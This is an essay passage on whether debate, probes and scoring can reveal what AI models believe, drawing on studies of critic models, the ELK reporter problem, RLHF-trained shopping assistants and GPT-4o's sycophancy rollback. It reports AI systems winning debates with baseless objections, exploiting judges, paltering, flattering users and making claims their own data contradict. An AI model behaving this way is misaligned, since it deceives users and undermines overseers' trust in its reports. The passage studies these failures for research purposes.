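According to Kenton and colleagues, debate training in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies partly to the easier problems in the Wells experiment, most of which the model could solve before training. The solver improved in both studies. A solver facing unfair criticism may still do better with a right answer than a wrong one, even if the judge's verdicts get worse.

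It isn't clear whether the critic has to learn. Kenton and colleagues also report that Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many arguments and keeping the most successful. They found that a critic raised accuracy, but that choosing its best arguments added little. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, having a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic. The solver might need longer training to learn to get past a critic that never changes.

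An older method trained the judge as well. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues gave models school mathematics problems. They rewarded one model for correct solutions that a small checking model accepted and another for wrong solutions that it accepted, and repeatedly retrained the checker to tell the two apart. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the honest model's solutions and worse at judging the deceptive model's, which had become more convincing. The honest model's solutions became easier to judge because its reward required a correct answer as well as the checker's acceptance. The experimenters could enforce that requirement only because they already had the answers.

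### When the arguers' motives matter less

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a debater's starting aim matters by telling the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but as training continued it began ignoring the instruction and solving the problems, and its accuracy reached about the same peak as before. The same thing happened without a critic, except that the solver later began exploiting the judge. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction is a much weaker influence than a motive acquired over long training, so the result may not hold for a model with a settled aim to deceive.

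The reward overrode good instructions just as easily. In most runs, the critic's instructions were to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often confirmed them, but later it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic instructed to attack. The solver could win most easily by being right, but a critic facing a correct solution could win only by making the judge doubt it.

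Even a critic that aimed at the truth might have struggled to convince the judge of it, as Palamedes did with his judges. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic when the judge reached the true verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for that instead.

Suppose the baker hires Ames, who earns his fee if she opens the shop, and Carver, who earns his if she doesn't. Neither wants what is best for her, but that doesn't matter when the question is the rent, because Carver, like the landlord who didn't want to lose her as a tenant, gains by showing her the clause. Neither man has evidence of what the neighbourhood will be like in five years, so on that question she may believe whichever one sounds surer.

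Even on the rent, she can tell whether the lease is fair only by reading the clause Carver complains about. His fee depends on her not moving, so he will complain about a fair lease as readily as an unfair one.

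## Comparing what an arguer says with what it believes

The baker would learn more from Carver's complaint about the lease if she knew whether he himself thought the lease was unfair. She can ask him, but he may lie. An experimenter studying a language model can also put the same question to it in a separate exchange, where it has nobody to convince, or look for the answer in its internal activity. "Belief" here means only what the model internally treats as true.

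### Two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an example to explain why it is hard to train a model to report what it believes. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly in that case, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the camera will show something false.

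The developers could add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
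- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would conclude, and gives that answer.

Wherever the person is right, the two give the same answer and get the same reward. They differ only when the video would fool a person. The developers need the reporter most in those cases, but they can't train on them because they don't know the right answers. The baker would have the same trouble if she tried to choose between Ames and Burke by asking them questions she could already answer.

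Like Ames, the human simulator bases its answers on a prediction about its listener rather than on the facts. It isn't a flatterer, though, since it will report that the diamond is gone if a person would see that.

Mistakes in the training data favor the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and a trick fools them in 10. The translator disagrees with those 10 labels and scores 99%, while the simulator copies the mistakes and scores 100%. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because even perfect labels would not favor the translator.

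The Alignment Research Center tests proposed solutions with a game in which a "builder" suggests a training method and a "breaker" describes a way it could fail. One suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers vary more when the predictor's internal state changes. A human simulator needs only the video, so its answers should vary less. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that would fit the video. Its answers would then vary a great deal without being more honest.

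These arguments show that a reporter's good record on questions people can check is weak evidence about its answers to questions they can't check. They don't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator, because the breaker only has to describe a possible failure.

### An index of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a measure of what Frankfurt called unconcern for the truth. For each of a set of statements, they record how probable the model thinks it is and whether the model claims that it is true. The *Bullshit Index* is one minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two:

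index = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*s* × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *m*₁ is the average belief in the statements the model calls true, *m*₀ is the average belief in those it calls false, *s* is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it calls true. An index near 0 means the model's claims follow its beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means its claims hardly depend on its beliefs.

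Suppose an arguer gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, which have a standard deviation of about 0.354. If it calls the first two true and the other two false, its average probability is 0.85 for the first pair and 0.15 for the second, so *r* is (0.7/0.354) × 0.5, or about 0.99. The table compares this with other things the arguer might say.

| Claims, in order | Average belief when he says "true" | Average belief when he says "false" | Correlation | Index |
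|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, true, true, false | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| False, false, true, true | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.99 | 0.01 |

The consistent liar in the last row gets the same index as the honest arguer in the first. That fits Frankfurt's view that a liar has to pay attention to the truth. Liang and colleagues tell the liar from the honest arguer by the sign of the correlation.

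The index is also undefined for an arguer who calls all four statements true, because there is no average belief for statements he calls false. He may be completely indifferent to the truth, or he may honestly believe all four. The index does not measure overconfidence either. If the four beliefs were 0.6, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.4, an arguer who declared the first two true and the others false would score 0.05, although he was nearly undecided about all of them.

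### Shopping assistants trained to satisfy

Liang and colleagues applied these ideas to an imaginary online shop. A user asks an assistant which of three products has some feature, such as an OLED screen. The user sees only the prices, while the assistant has a list of each product's features. The researchers edited the list so that the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. They compared two small language models before and after RLHF aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often each assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

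| What the assistant's list said | Llama-3-8B, before and after training | Llama-2-7B, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

Hahn and Oaksford's Bayesian measure shows how much less the shopper could learn from the assistant's claim after training. Suppose she thinks the product is equally likely to have the feature or lack it, and the assistant's list shows which is true. Before training, hearing Llama-3-8B say that the product had the feature should have raised her estimate of the probability that it did from 50% to 88%. After training, it should have raised her estimate only to 59%.

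The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). In the example with four statements, calling one disbelieved statement true raised the index by slightly more. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training left the models' beliefs mostly intact but made the models less committed to reporting them.

The measure of belief behind this conclusion is crude. The researchers asked the model whether the product had the feature, offered only "yes" and "no", and used the probability the model gave to the start of each reply. A model with no information could not answer "uncertain", although the question about its claims offered that option. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. This weakness matters less when the feature was absent, because what the assistant told the shopper then contradicted the list it had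 been given. Such claims became several times as common, and that result does not depend on how belief is measured.

They also report indexes of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on scenarios in which an assistant recommends something with a known drawback, such as a risky investment fund. These results deserve less weight because the researchers used only cases where they had told the model about the drawback. Its belief in the drawback should hardly have varied, and claims can't correlate with a belief that stays the same. The published correlations also don't match the indexes. The correlation given for GPT-4o-mini, −0.48, would make its index 0.52.

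Some of the worst advice contained no false statement. *Paltering* means saying true things in order to mislead, as Ames does when he talks about the busy street. In one case, a shopper needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, and the list didn't give the cheapest model's filter type. Before training, the assistant recommended a model that had the filter. Afterwards, it recommended the cheapest as one that "may meet your requirement" and praised it for being easy to empty. Paltering became much more common with training, and the harm associated with it, measured by how well the purchase served the shopper, nearly doubled. It did more harm than unsupported claims. An index that compares beliefs and claims one statement at a time can miss paltering, because the assistant may believe everything it says.

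People who saw only the conversations agreed little on whether an assistant was paltering. Ten people judged each of 30 replies to shoppers, investors and other clients, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement. Agreement was only slightly higher for empty rhetoric and unsupported claims, at 0.18 each. It is hard to tell a misleading omission from ignorance without seeing what the assistant knew.

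### Arguing for one's own view

The side an arguer picks may also reveal something. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models 300 questions: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of the questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who badly needs to pass. The researchers asked each question five times, then reworded it, and dropped any that a model answered inconsistently. That left 145 questions, and they treated a model's usual answer to each as its belief.

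The researchers next told each model that its goal was to convince a judge, described a judge who was likely to disagree with it, and let it choose a side. The models often switched to the judge's side. When the researchers didn't describe the judge, the models rarely abandoned their own view. Claude and Gemini switched more often when they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they had one.

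An arguer that aims to convince rather than to say what is true would choose this way, but the models had instructions to win. Someone who picks the easier side in a debating game may still care about the truth in the rest of his life. The experiment shows that the models could predict how a judge would receive an argument and act on that prediction when asked to persuade. It doesn't show what they would do if someone asked them for advice.

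The judge in the debates was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. Each debater argued both for and against its own view. All four were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, both in debates and as lone consultants. But when GPT-5-chat compared each debater's arguments for the two sides, it tended to rate those against the debater's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

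Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and leads people to tell longer, more elaborate stories, which may look like better arguments. They add that nobody knows whether this is true of language models.

The judge's own opinions may explain both results. When the same question came up repeatedly with different debaters, the judge's decisions agreed with one another about 78% of the time in consultancy and about 85% in debate, on a measure that can't go below 50%. One question was whether a judge in a criminal case should take a bribe. If every model involved believes he shouldn't, a debater arguing against the bribe is defending both its own view and the judge model's. It will win more often without being any better at arguing, and a debater arguing for the bribe will have to work harder to make a case. Testing whether belief itself helps would require looking at the questions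 on which debater and judge disagree. Belief didn't always help in the quiz on physics and probability, where the human persuaders did best when defending right answers they had themselves rejected.

### Reading belief from the inside

If a model is asked what it believes, whatever distorts its other answers may distort that one too. Researchers have therefore tried to read beliefs from a model's internal activity. As a model processes a statement, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and treats a high total as "true" and a low one as "false". Researchers choose the weights using statements they already know to be true or false, then test the probe on new statements.

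But the probe is itself a kind of reporter, and training it on statements that people can label raises the same difficulty as training a reporter about the diamond. Language models learn from text by writers who believe different things. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes the view that models simulate speakers, some truthful and some not, and that this affects how they represent truth. On that view, a probe may detect what some well-informed speaker would say. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses an even weaker notion of the "truth" that models encode, namely consistency with most of their training examples.

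For a statement like "Paris is in France", these are all the same, but they differ when most writers are wrong or nobody has written down the answer. If Ames were a language model, a probe might show that he represented "busy streets are good for shops" as true, but it would be much harder to establish whether he had formed a view about this particular shop.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested part of this objection by having models play historical characters. A model playing Charles Darwin, for example, should accept that light travels through the luminiferous aether, an invisible substance that physicists have since rejected. If the probe reads what the current speaker would say, it should start to score such statements as true.

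The researchers trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also had the model assert a false claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. These results are for Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two main models.

| Training | Rise in the probe's score for false statements | False claims defended when challenged |
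|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training on a character's values and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that produces "emergent misalignment" | 0.28 | 56% |

In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly much more widely. The rise of 0.28 is for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible, and the 56% covers a wider range of subjects. The false statements in that row aren't about Darwin's science.

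Models trained to answer in character said they were the character 98% of the time, but the probe's scores hardly rose, so the probe wasn't simply detecting what the current speaker would say. The role did have some effect, because for all 15 historical characters, falsehoods the character would have believed did better in the probe's scores than falsehoods he would have rejected.

The probe could still be measuring whether a statement matches a modern encyclopedia. After the in-character training, the outdated beliefs scored 0.43, so they were probably near 0.38 before it. A perfect truth detector would have scored them close to 0. They may have scored higher because many old texts present them as true, or only because the probe is less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than belief.

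According to *Not One Belief* (2026), earlier researchers found that a model may encode the right answer while giving a wrong one, which offers some hope of detecting the mismatch. But they also found that signals of truthfulness carry over poorly from one set of questions to another. Probe readings can also shift during a conversation. In dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept, so an observer who checked it after an argument might learn only how the argument had turned out.

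### Keeping the truth or losing it

The shopping assistants said a product had a feature when they seemed to know it didn't. In the Old Bailey experiment, by contrast, Wei and colleagues found that training on a juror's belief made the prosecutors worse at recognising their own inventions. The two experiments used different tests, so their results need not conflict.

The assistant only had to find one entry in a short list, while the prosecutor had to decide whether anything in a whole body of evidence supported a claim. Training might easily make a model worse at this harder judgement while leaving it able to look something up.

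Both groups of researchers also measured belief by asking the model. The prosecutors may have answered from a habit of siding with the prosecution, even when asked outside the trial. Wei and colleagues didn't use probes, which might have shown whether the models still represented the inventions as false.

A third possibility is that both results are right and the damage is greater when the task is more demanding. A shopping assistant can satisfy the user with a single false "yes", but a prosecutor has to build a case over three turns and answer the juror's doubts. That may be easier for a model that treats its own inventions as part of the record. The role-playing experiments show that some training mainly changes what a model says, while other training also changes what a probe finds inside it.

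*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a particularly large internal change. The researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal state into words, and counted the words related to falsity. When the instructions contained a false statement, the tool's output for the original model included many such words. After further training it included fewer, and almost none when a tag marked the statement as a fact. To check whether the training had only changed how the model represented falsity, so that the tool could no longer read it, the researchers refitted the tool to each trained model. The results stayed the same.

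Perhaps a model under pressure to persuade first stops reporting what is true and later stops keeping track of it. None of these studies followed one model through both stages. A study that did so would need to record the model's claims, its answers to direct questions and a probe's readings at several points in training, for both easy and hard facts. If the probe still classified a made-up claim as false after the model had begun to call it true, the model would have kept the information but stopped using it in its answers.

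The probe would need retraining along the way. Sturgeon and colleagues found that emergent misalignment rotated the direction that separates true from false by about 55 degrees, so an old probe might miss a belief that was still there.

An observer can detect a gap between claim and belief only while the arguer still holds the original belief. If the prosecutor comes to believe its inventions, its claims will match its beliefs again and its Bullshit Index will fall, though it is no more honest about the evidence than before. It will then resemble Ames after he has talked himself into recommending the shop, and the observer will have to check its claims against the evidence.

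## The record outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, people can sometimes check an arguer's claims against later events, without having to set up a test. If he predicts that a government will fall, anyone who recorded the prediction can see whether it did. But few people keep such records, and many public predictions are too vague to check.

### Pundits and their forecasts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected about 82,000 probability estimates from them over nearly two decades. Typically, the experts estimated how likely something, such as a party's share of seats, was to stay about the same, rise or fall, dividing 100% among the three outcomes. Tetlock then waited to see which outcome occurred.

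He scored them on *calibration* and *discrimination*. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because he gives rainy and dry days the same probability.

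On average, the experts did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules such as extending the recent trend. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain didn't. They beat a group of undergraduates, so knowing something helped. But specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields.

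The experts' accuracy depended more on how they reasoned than on what they had studied or how they voted. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale from "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, to "foxes", who draw on many small ones and often add a "however". The foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialty, perhaps because they knew enough to build a strong case for whatever their theory implied. The debaters who spent 15 minutes looking for reasons on one side had the same problem on a smaller scale.

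Tetlock also found that the experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident and less accurate than the rest. Producers may prefer guests who tell a simple story and sound sure of it. Fame may also make people overconfident, or push them to comment on more than they know. Tetlock's data are correlational, so they can't separate these explanations. In Radzevick and Moore's experiment, competition for customers made advisers more overconfident. This shows that demand can have this effect, but not that it explains the overconfidence of Tetlock's pundits.

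The experts didn't always learn much from being wrong, either. Many said that they had almost been right, that something unforeseeable had intervened, or that the event was still on its way. Some of these excuses may have been true. But an adviser who can always use one of them will rarely have to admit he was wrong, unless somebody makes him write down beforehand what would count as a mistake.

### Forecasters who are scored

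Forecasting tournaments do that. Between 2011 and 2015, an agency that funds research for American intelligence services ran one on several hundred questions, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a certain date. The organisers used the *Brier score*, a penalty that gives forecasters a reason to say what they think. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the distance between the probability announced and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but announces *q* expects a penalty of

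*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Ames can't change the first term on the right, which is smallest when he is nearly certain. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only if he announces what he believes. If he thinks the shop has a 60% chance but says 90% to sound confident, his expected penalty rises from 0.24 to 0.33, even though the baker would have paid him more for saying 90%.

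The rule works less well if only the winner gets anything, since a cautious forecaster seldom comes first and a reckless one occasionally does.

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the team that won. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive about an hour's training in probability or none, and to work alone or in groups. Training and working in groups both made forecasts more accurate. The best 2% of forecasters in one year stayed well ahead in the next, which they wouldn't have done through luck alone.

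The random assignment is good evidence that training and teamwork helped, but not that scoring did, because the team scored everybody. The volunteers also did much better than Tetlock's pundits had, but they chose to enter a contest about accuracy, and most of their questions closed within a year. Scoring certainly made it easier for an observer to tell good forecasters from confident ones, because he could look at the table instead of listening to them.

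### An update that users liked

Users of public language models judge the models' answers within seconds. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to withdraw the update four days after it started releasing it.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, as the earlier experiments on sycophancy also found. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main signal that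 had limited sycophancy.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes the new version of ChatGPT praising almost any idea a user had, however impractical or harmful. OpenAI said it also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The update did well on OpenAI's tests with fixed sets of questions, but none of the tests required before release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In that trial it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and how much people used the model. Users' approval was therefore part of both the reward and the check on the reward's effects. Such a check can't reveal a divergence case, just as the baker couldn't find out about the lease by reporting how satisfied she was with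 Ames.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to users' approval, which it later called the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

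OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so this does not prove that thumbs-up training produces flattery. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. To isolate the cause, someone would need to train the model again with everything except the new signal, and OpenAI describes no such test.

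User feedback also helped alert the company. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A person may enjoy each compliment and still get tired of an assistant that flatters them all day. This limits how far a reception-optimiser can go, but only where the audience eventually notices. Praise for a terrible business plan is easy to notice, but users would have had much less reason to complain if the model had learned to agree only on points they couldn't check.

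### Tuning for a public leaderboard

Developers also compete in public for approval. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website vote between pairs of anonymous replies, and companies quote the resulting ranking in their announcements. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second.

The model in second place was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, and Meta had released a different version. The site's organisers said Meta should have made this clearer, published over 2,000 of the comparisons, and tightened their rules. They also said style and tone had been important factors in the votes. The experimental version tended to write long, chatty replies full of emojis. When the released version was added to the ranking, it ranked about 32nd.

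The fall shows that voters liked one version much more than the other. The votes don't measure accuracy, so the fall doesn't show that the more popular version was less accurate.

Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond Meta. They reported that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the one they chose, and that Meta had tested 27 before the release of Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received about 30%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies.

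If 27 versions of a model are equally good and chance typically moves each one's score by about 10 points, the luckiest will score about 20 points too high. A company that publishes only that score will seem to have improved its model when it hasn't.

The organisers replied that many of the paper's figures were wrong, that every developer could test privately, and that they published scores only for models that developers released. They objected in particular to the assumption that the versions are equally good, which would mean that only luck separates the highest scorer from the rest.

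The reply is right that some versions really please voters more, and an advantage due to luck should fade as new votes come in after release. But picking the version that voters like best also optimises for reception, even if nobody trains on the votes. Khan and colleagues selected arguments in much the same way, and with a single arguer this made judges less accurate. Fairer access to the site would make the contest between companies fairer, but it would not make voters better at recognising a correct answer.

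### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians have a much stricter check than votes. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the company posed about 4,000 problems. Several of the manuscripts' results, if correct, would be among the most important in their fields. According to one, the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out.

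About 42% of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. For these results, as with an interactive proof, the reader doesn't have to trust the author. For the others, she still has to read the argument or find someone who can. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

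Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. The error rate across all 722 is unknown, because experts had barely started to read the others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

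Reading them may take years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, thought seven were relevant, and found that only one had a Lean proof. The usual signs of competence don't help much either. Mathematicians normally take fluent use of technical terms as evidence that an author is competent, but in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford describes models making mistakes that no human who understood the vocabulary would make. A model can use the terms fluently without understanding them, much as Nguyen feared that ideas can feel clear without being understood.

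Even a Lean proof guarantees only what the Lean code states. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* and noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking that match is easier than checking a proof. The statement about the zeta function takes only nine lines and uses a standard definition, so there is little room for a mistake.

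A paper can also differ from the code that the computer checked. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two solutions. Even so, the computer hadn't checked the argument that readers of the paper saw.

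OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement of the 722 manuscripts, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, what it rewarded the model for, so we can't infer anything from the errors about the effects of training on approval. The errors do show how much an audience gains from a check that doesn't depend on its own judgement, and how much work is left when fewer than half of the claims have such a check.

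### Research that the experts rejected

Most research has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Conferences rely on reviewers, whose verdicts are unreliable. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also generate many papers cheaply, submit them all, and report only the acceptances.

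In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used stricter judges. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work for long periods without help. The agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the data given to a certain kind of model. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they reviewed the agents' work as if for a conference.

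Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and more money for computing. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but both papers failed.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Changed-data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
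| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods bizarre. He thought the traits it studied seemed hand-picked, there was too little data, and one measure might have been circular. In the other paper, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers found the writing so dense that they could hardly tell what mattered.

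The agents had worked much as this suggests, starting with sensible ideas close to the authors' own, testing them on small samples, and dropping them too soon. One had planned about two days of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Each spent less than half of its budget for the model.

The agents could also ask other AI systems for reviews, and these reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The review tool built into each agent's setup never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats rather than designing better experiments. An outside tool was more lenient about early drafts, and both agents gave its praise too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well as the built-in tool.

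These agents were honest about what they had found but poor at finding things out, more like Burke on a careless day than like sophists. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims in favour of dull negative ones. A reader who saw only the rejections couldn't have told their failure from a bluffer's.

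Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results on one of the questions. In the mathematics work, OpenAI used a different, unreleased model and published 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, while Kirgis and colleagues reported on every question they set. The contrast between the two therefore doesn't establish that AI does well wherever a computer can check the answer and badly elsewhere. It does show how differently the two audiences could respond. Anyone can run a Lean proof, but it took people who had worked on the same question for months to say with confidence what was wrong with the agents' papers.

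### Fields without an answer key

Unlike those reviewers, no philosopher has an answer that everyone else accepts. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 59% said that free will is compatible with determinism, 19% that we have free will and determinism is false, and 11% that we have no free will. A model trained on philosophers' approval would learn that defending the majority view is safest. The model would be right if that view is true, but the ratings would not have rewarded being right over being popular.

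The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) asks whether AI systems could do the research needed to make AI safe. He distinguishes three kinds of research: work where a method's success can be measured numerically, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual work, which people can assess mainly by thinking about the arguments. He expects conceptual work to be the hardest to hand over, since an AI could produce something that its judges wrongly find convincing. But he doesn't think it is hopeless, because people could use other AI systems to help them criticise the output. They could also study the process that produced it, for example by looking inside the model or testing its behaviour on questions whose answers they know.

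Cohen advised critics of bullshit to look at the product rather than the process, and Carlsmith's proposal looks at both. But testing a model where people know the answers has the same problem as the two reporters in the diamond example. A model that reasons carefully about mathematics may not do so in ethics, where nobody can check its answers.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about this, is more pessimistic. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he suggests that philosophy resembles an endless debate, because someone may always find a new argument that overturns the current conclusion. Judges who pick a winner after three rounds, or after a century, are rewarding whoever is ahead at that point. He also points out that we don't understand what philosophical reasoning is or why it should lead to the truth, so we can't write down what to reward instead. In a 2024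 post, he compares philosophy to the hands that image generators used to draw badly. Anyone can see that a hand has six fingers, but hardly anyone can see at a glance that an argument in ethics is bad, and there is less money in fixing bad philosophy.

Dai may be underrating the checks that philosophers have. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published a paper of about three pages against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. He described people who had good reasons for a belief that turned out to be true only by luck. Most readers agreed at once that these people lacked knowledge, and the paper changed the minds of most of the profession without help from its author's reputation. Readers could test the counterexamples for themselves, much as they can test the puzzle about Anna, Ben and Clara. But they had to rely on their intuitions, and Dai could reply that everyone's intuitions may be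 wrong in the same way.

Checks of this kind are also better at refuting a theory than at establishing one. Philosophers have since proposed dozens of replacements for the old definition of knowledge and found counterexamples to many of them, but have not agreed on any. A model trained to survive philosophers' objections would probably learn to avoid the mistakes they can recognise, but where they can't recognise a mistake, it would still be learning what they like.
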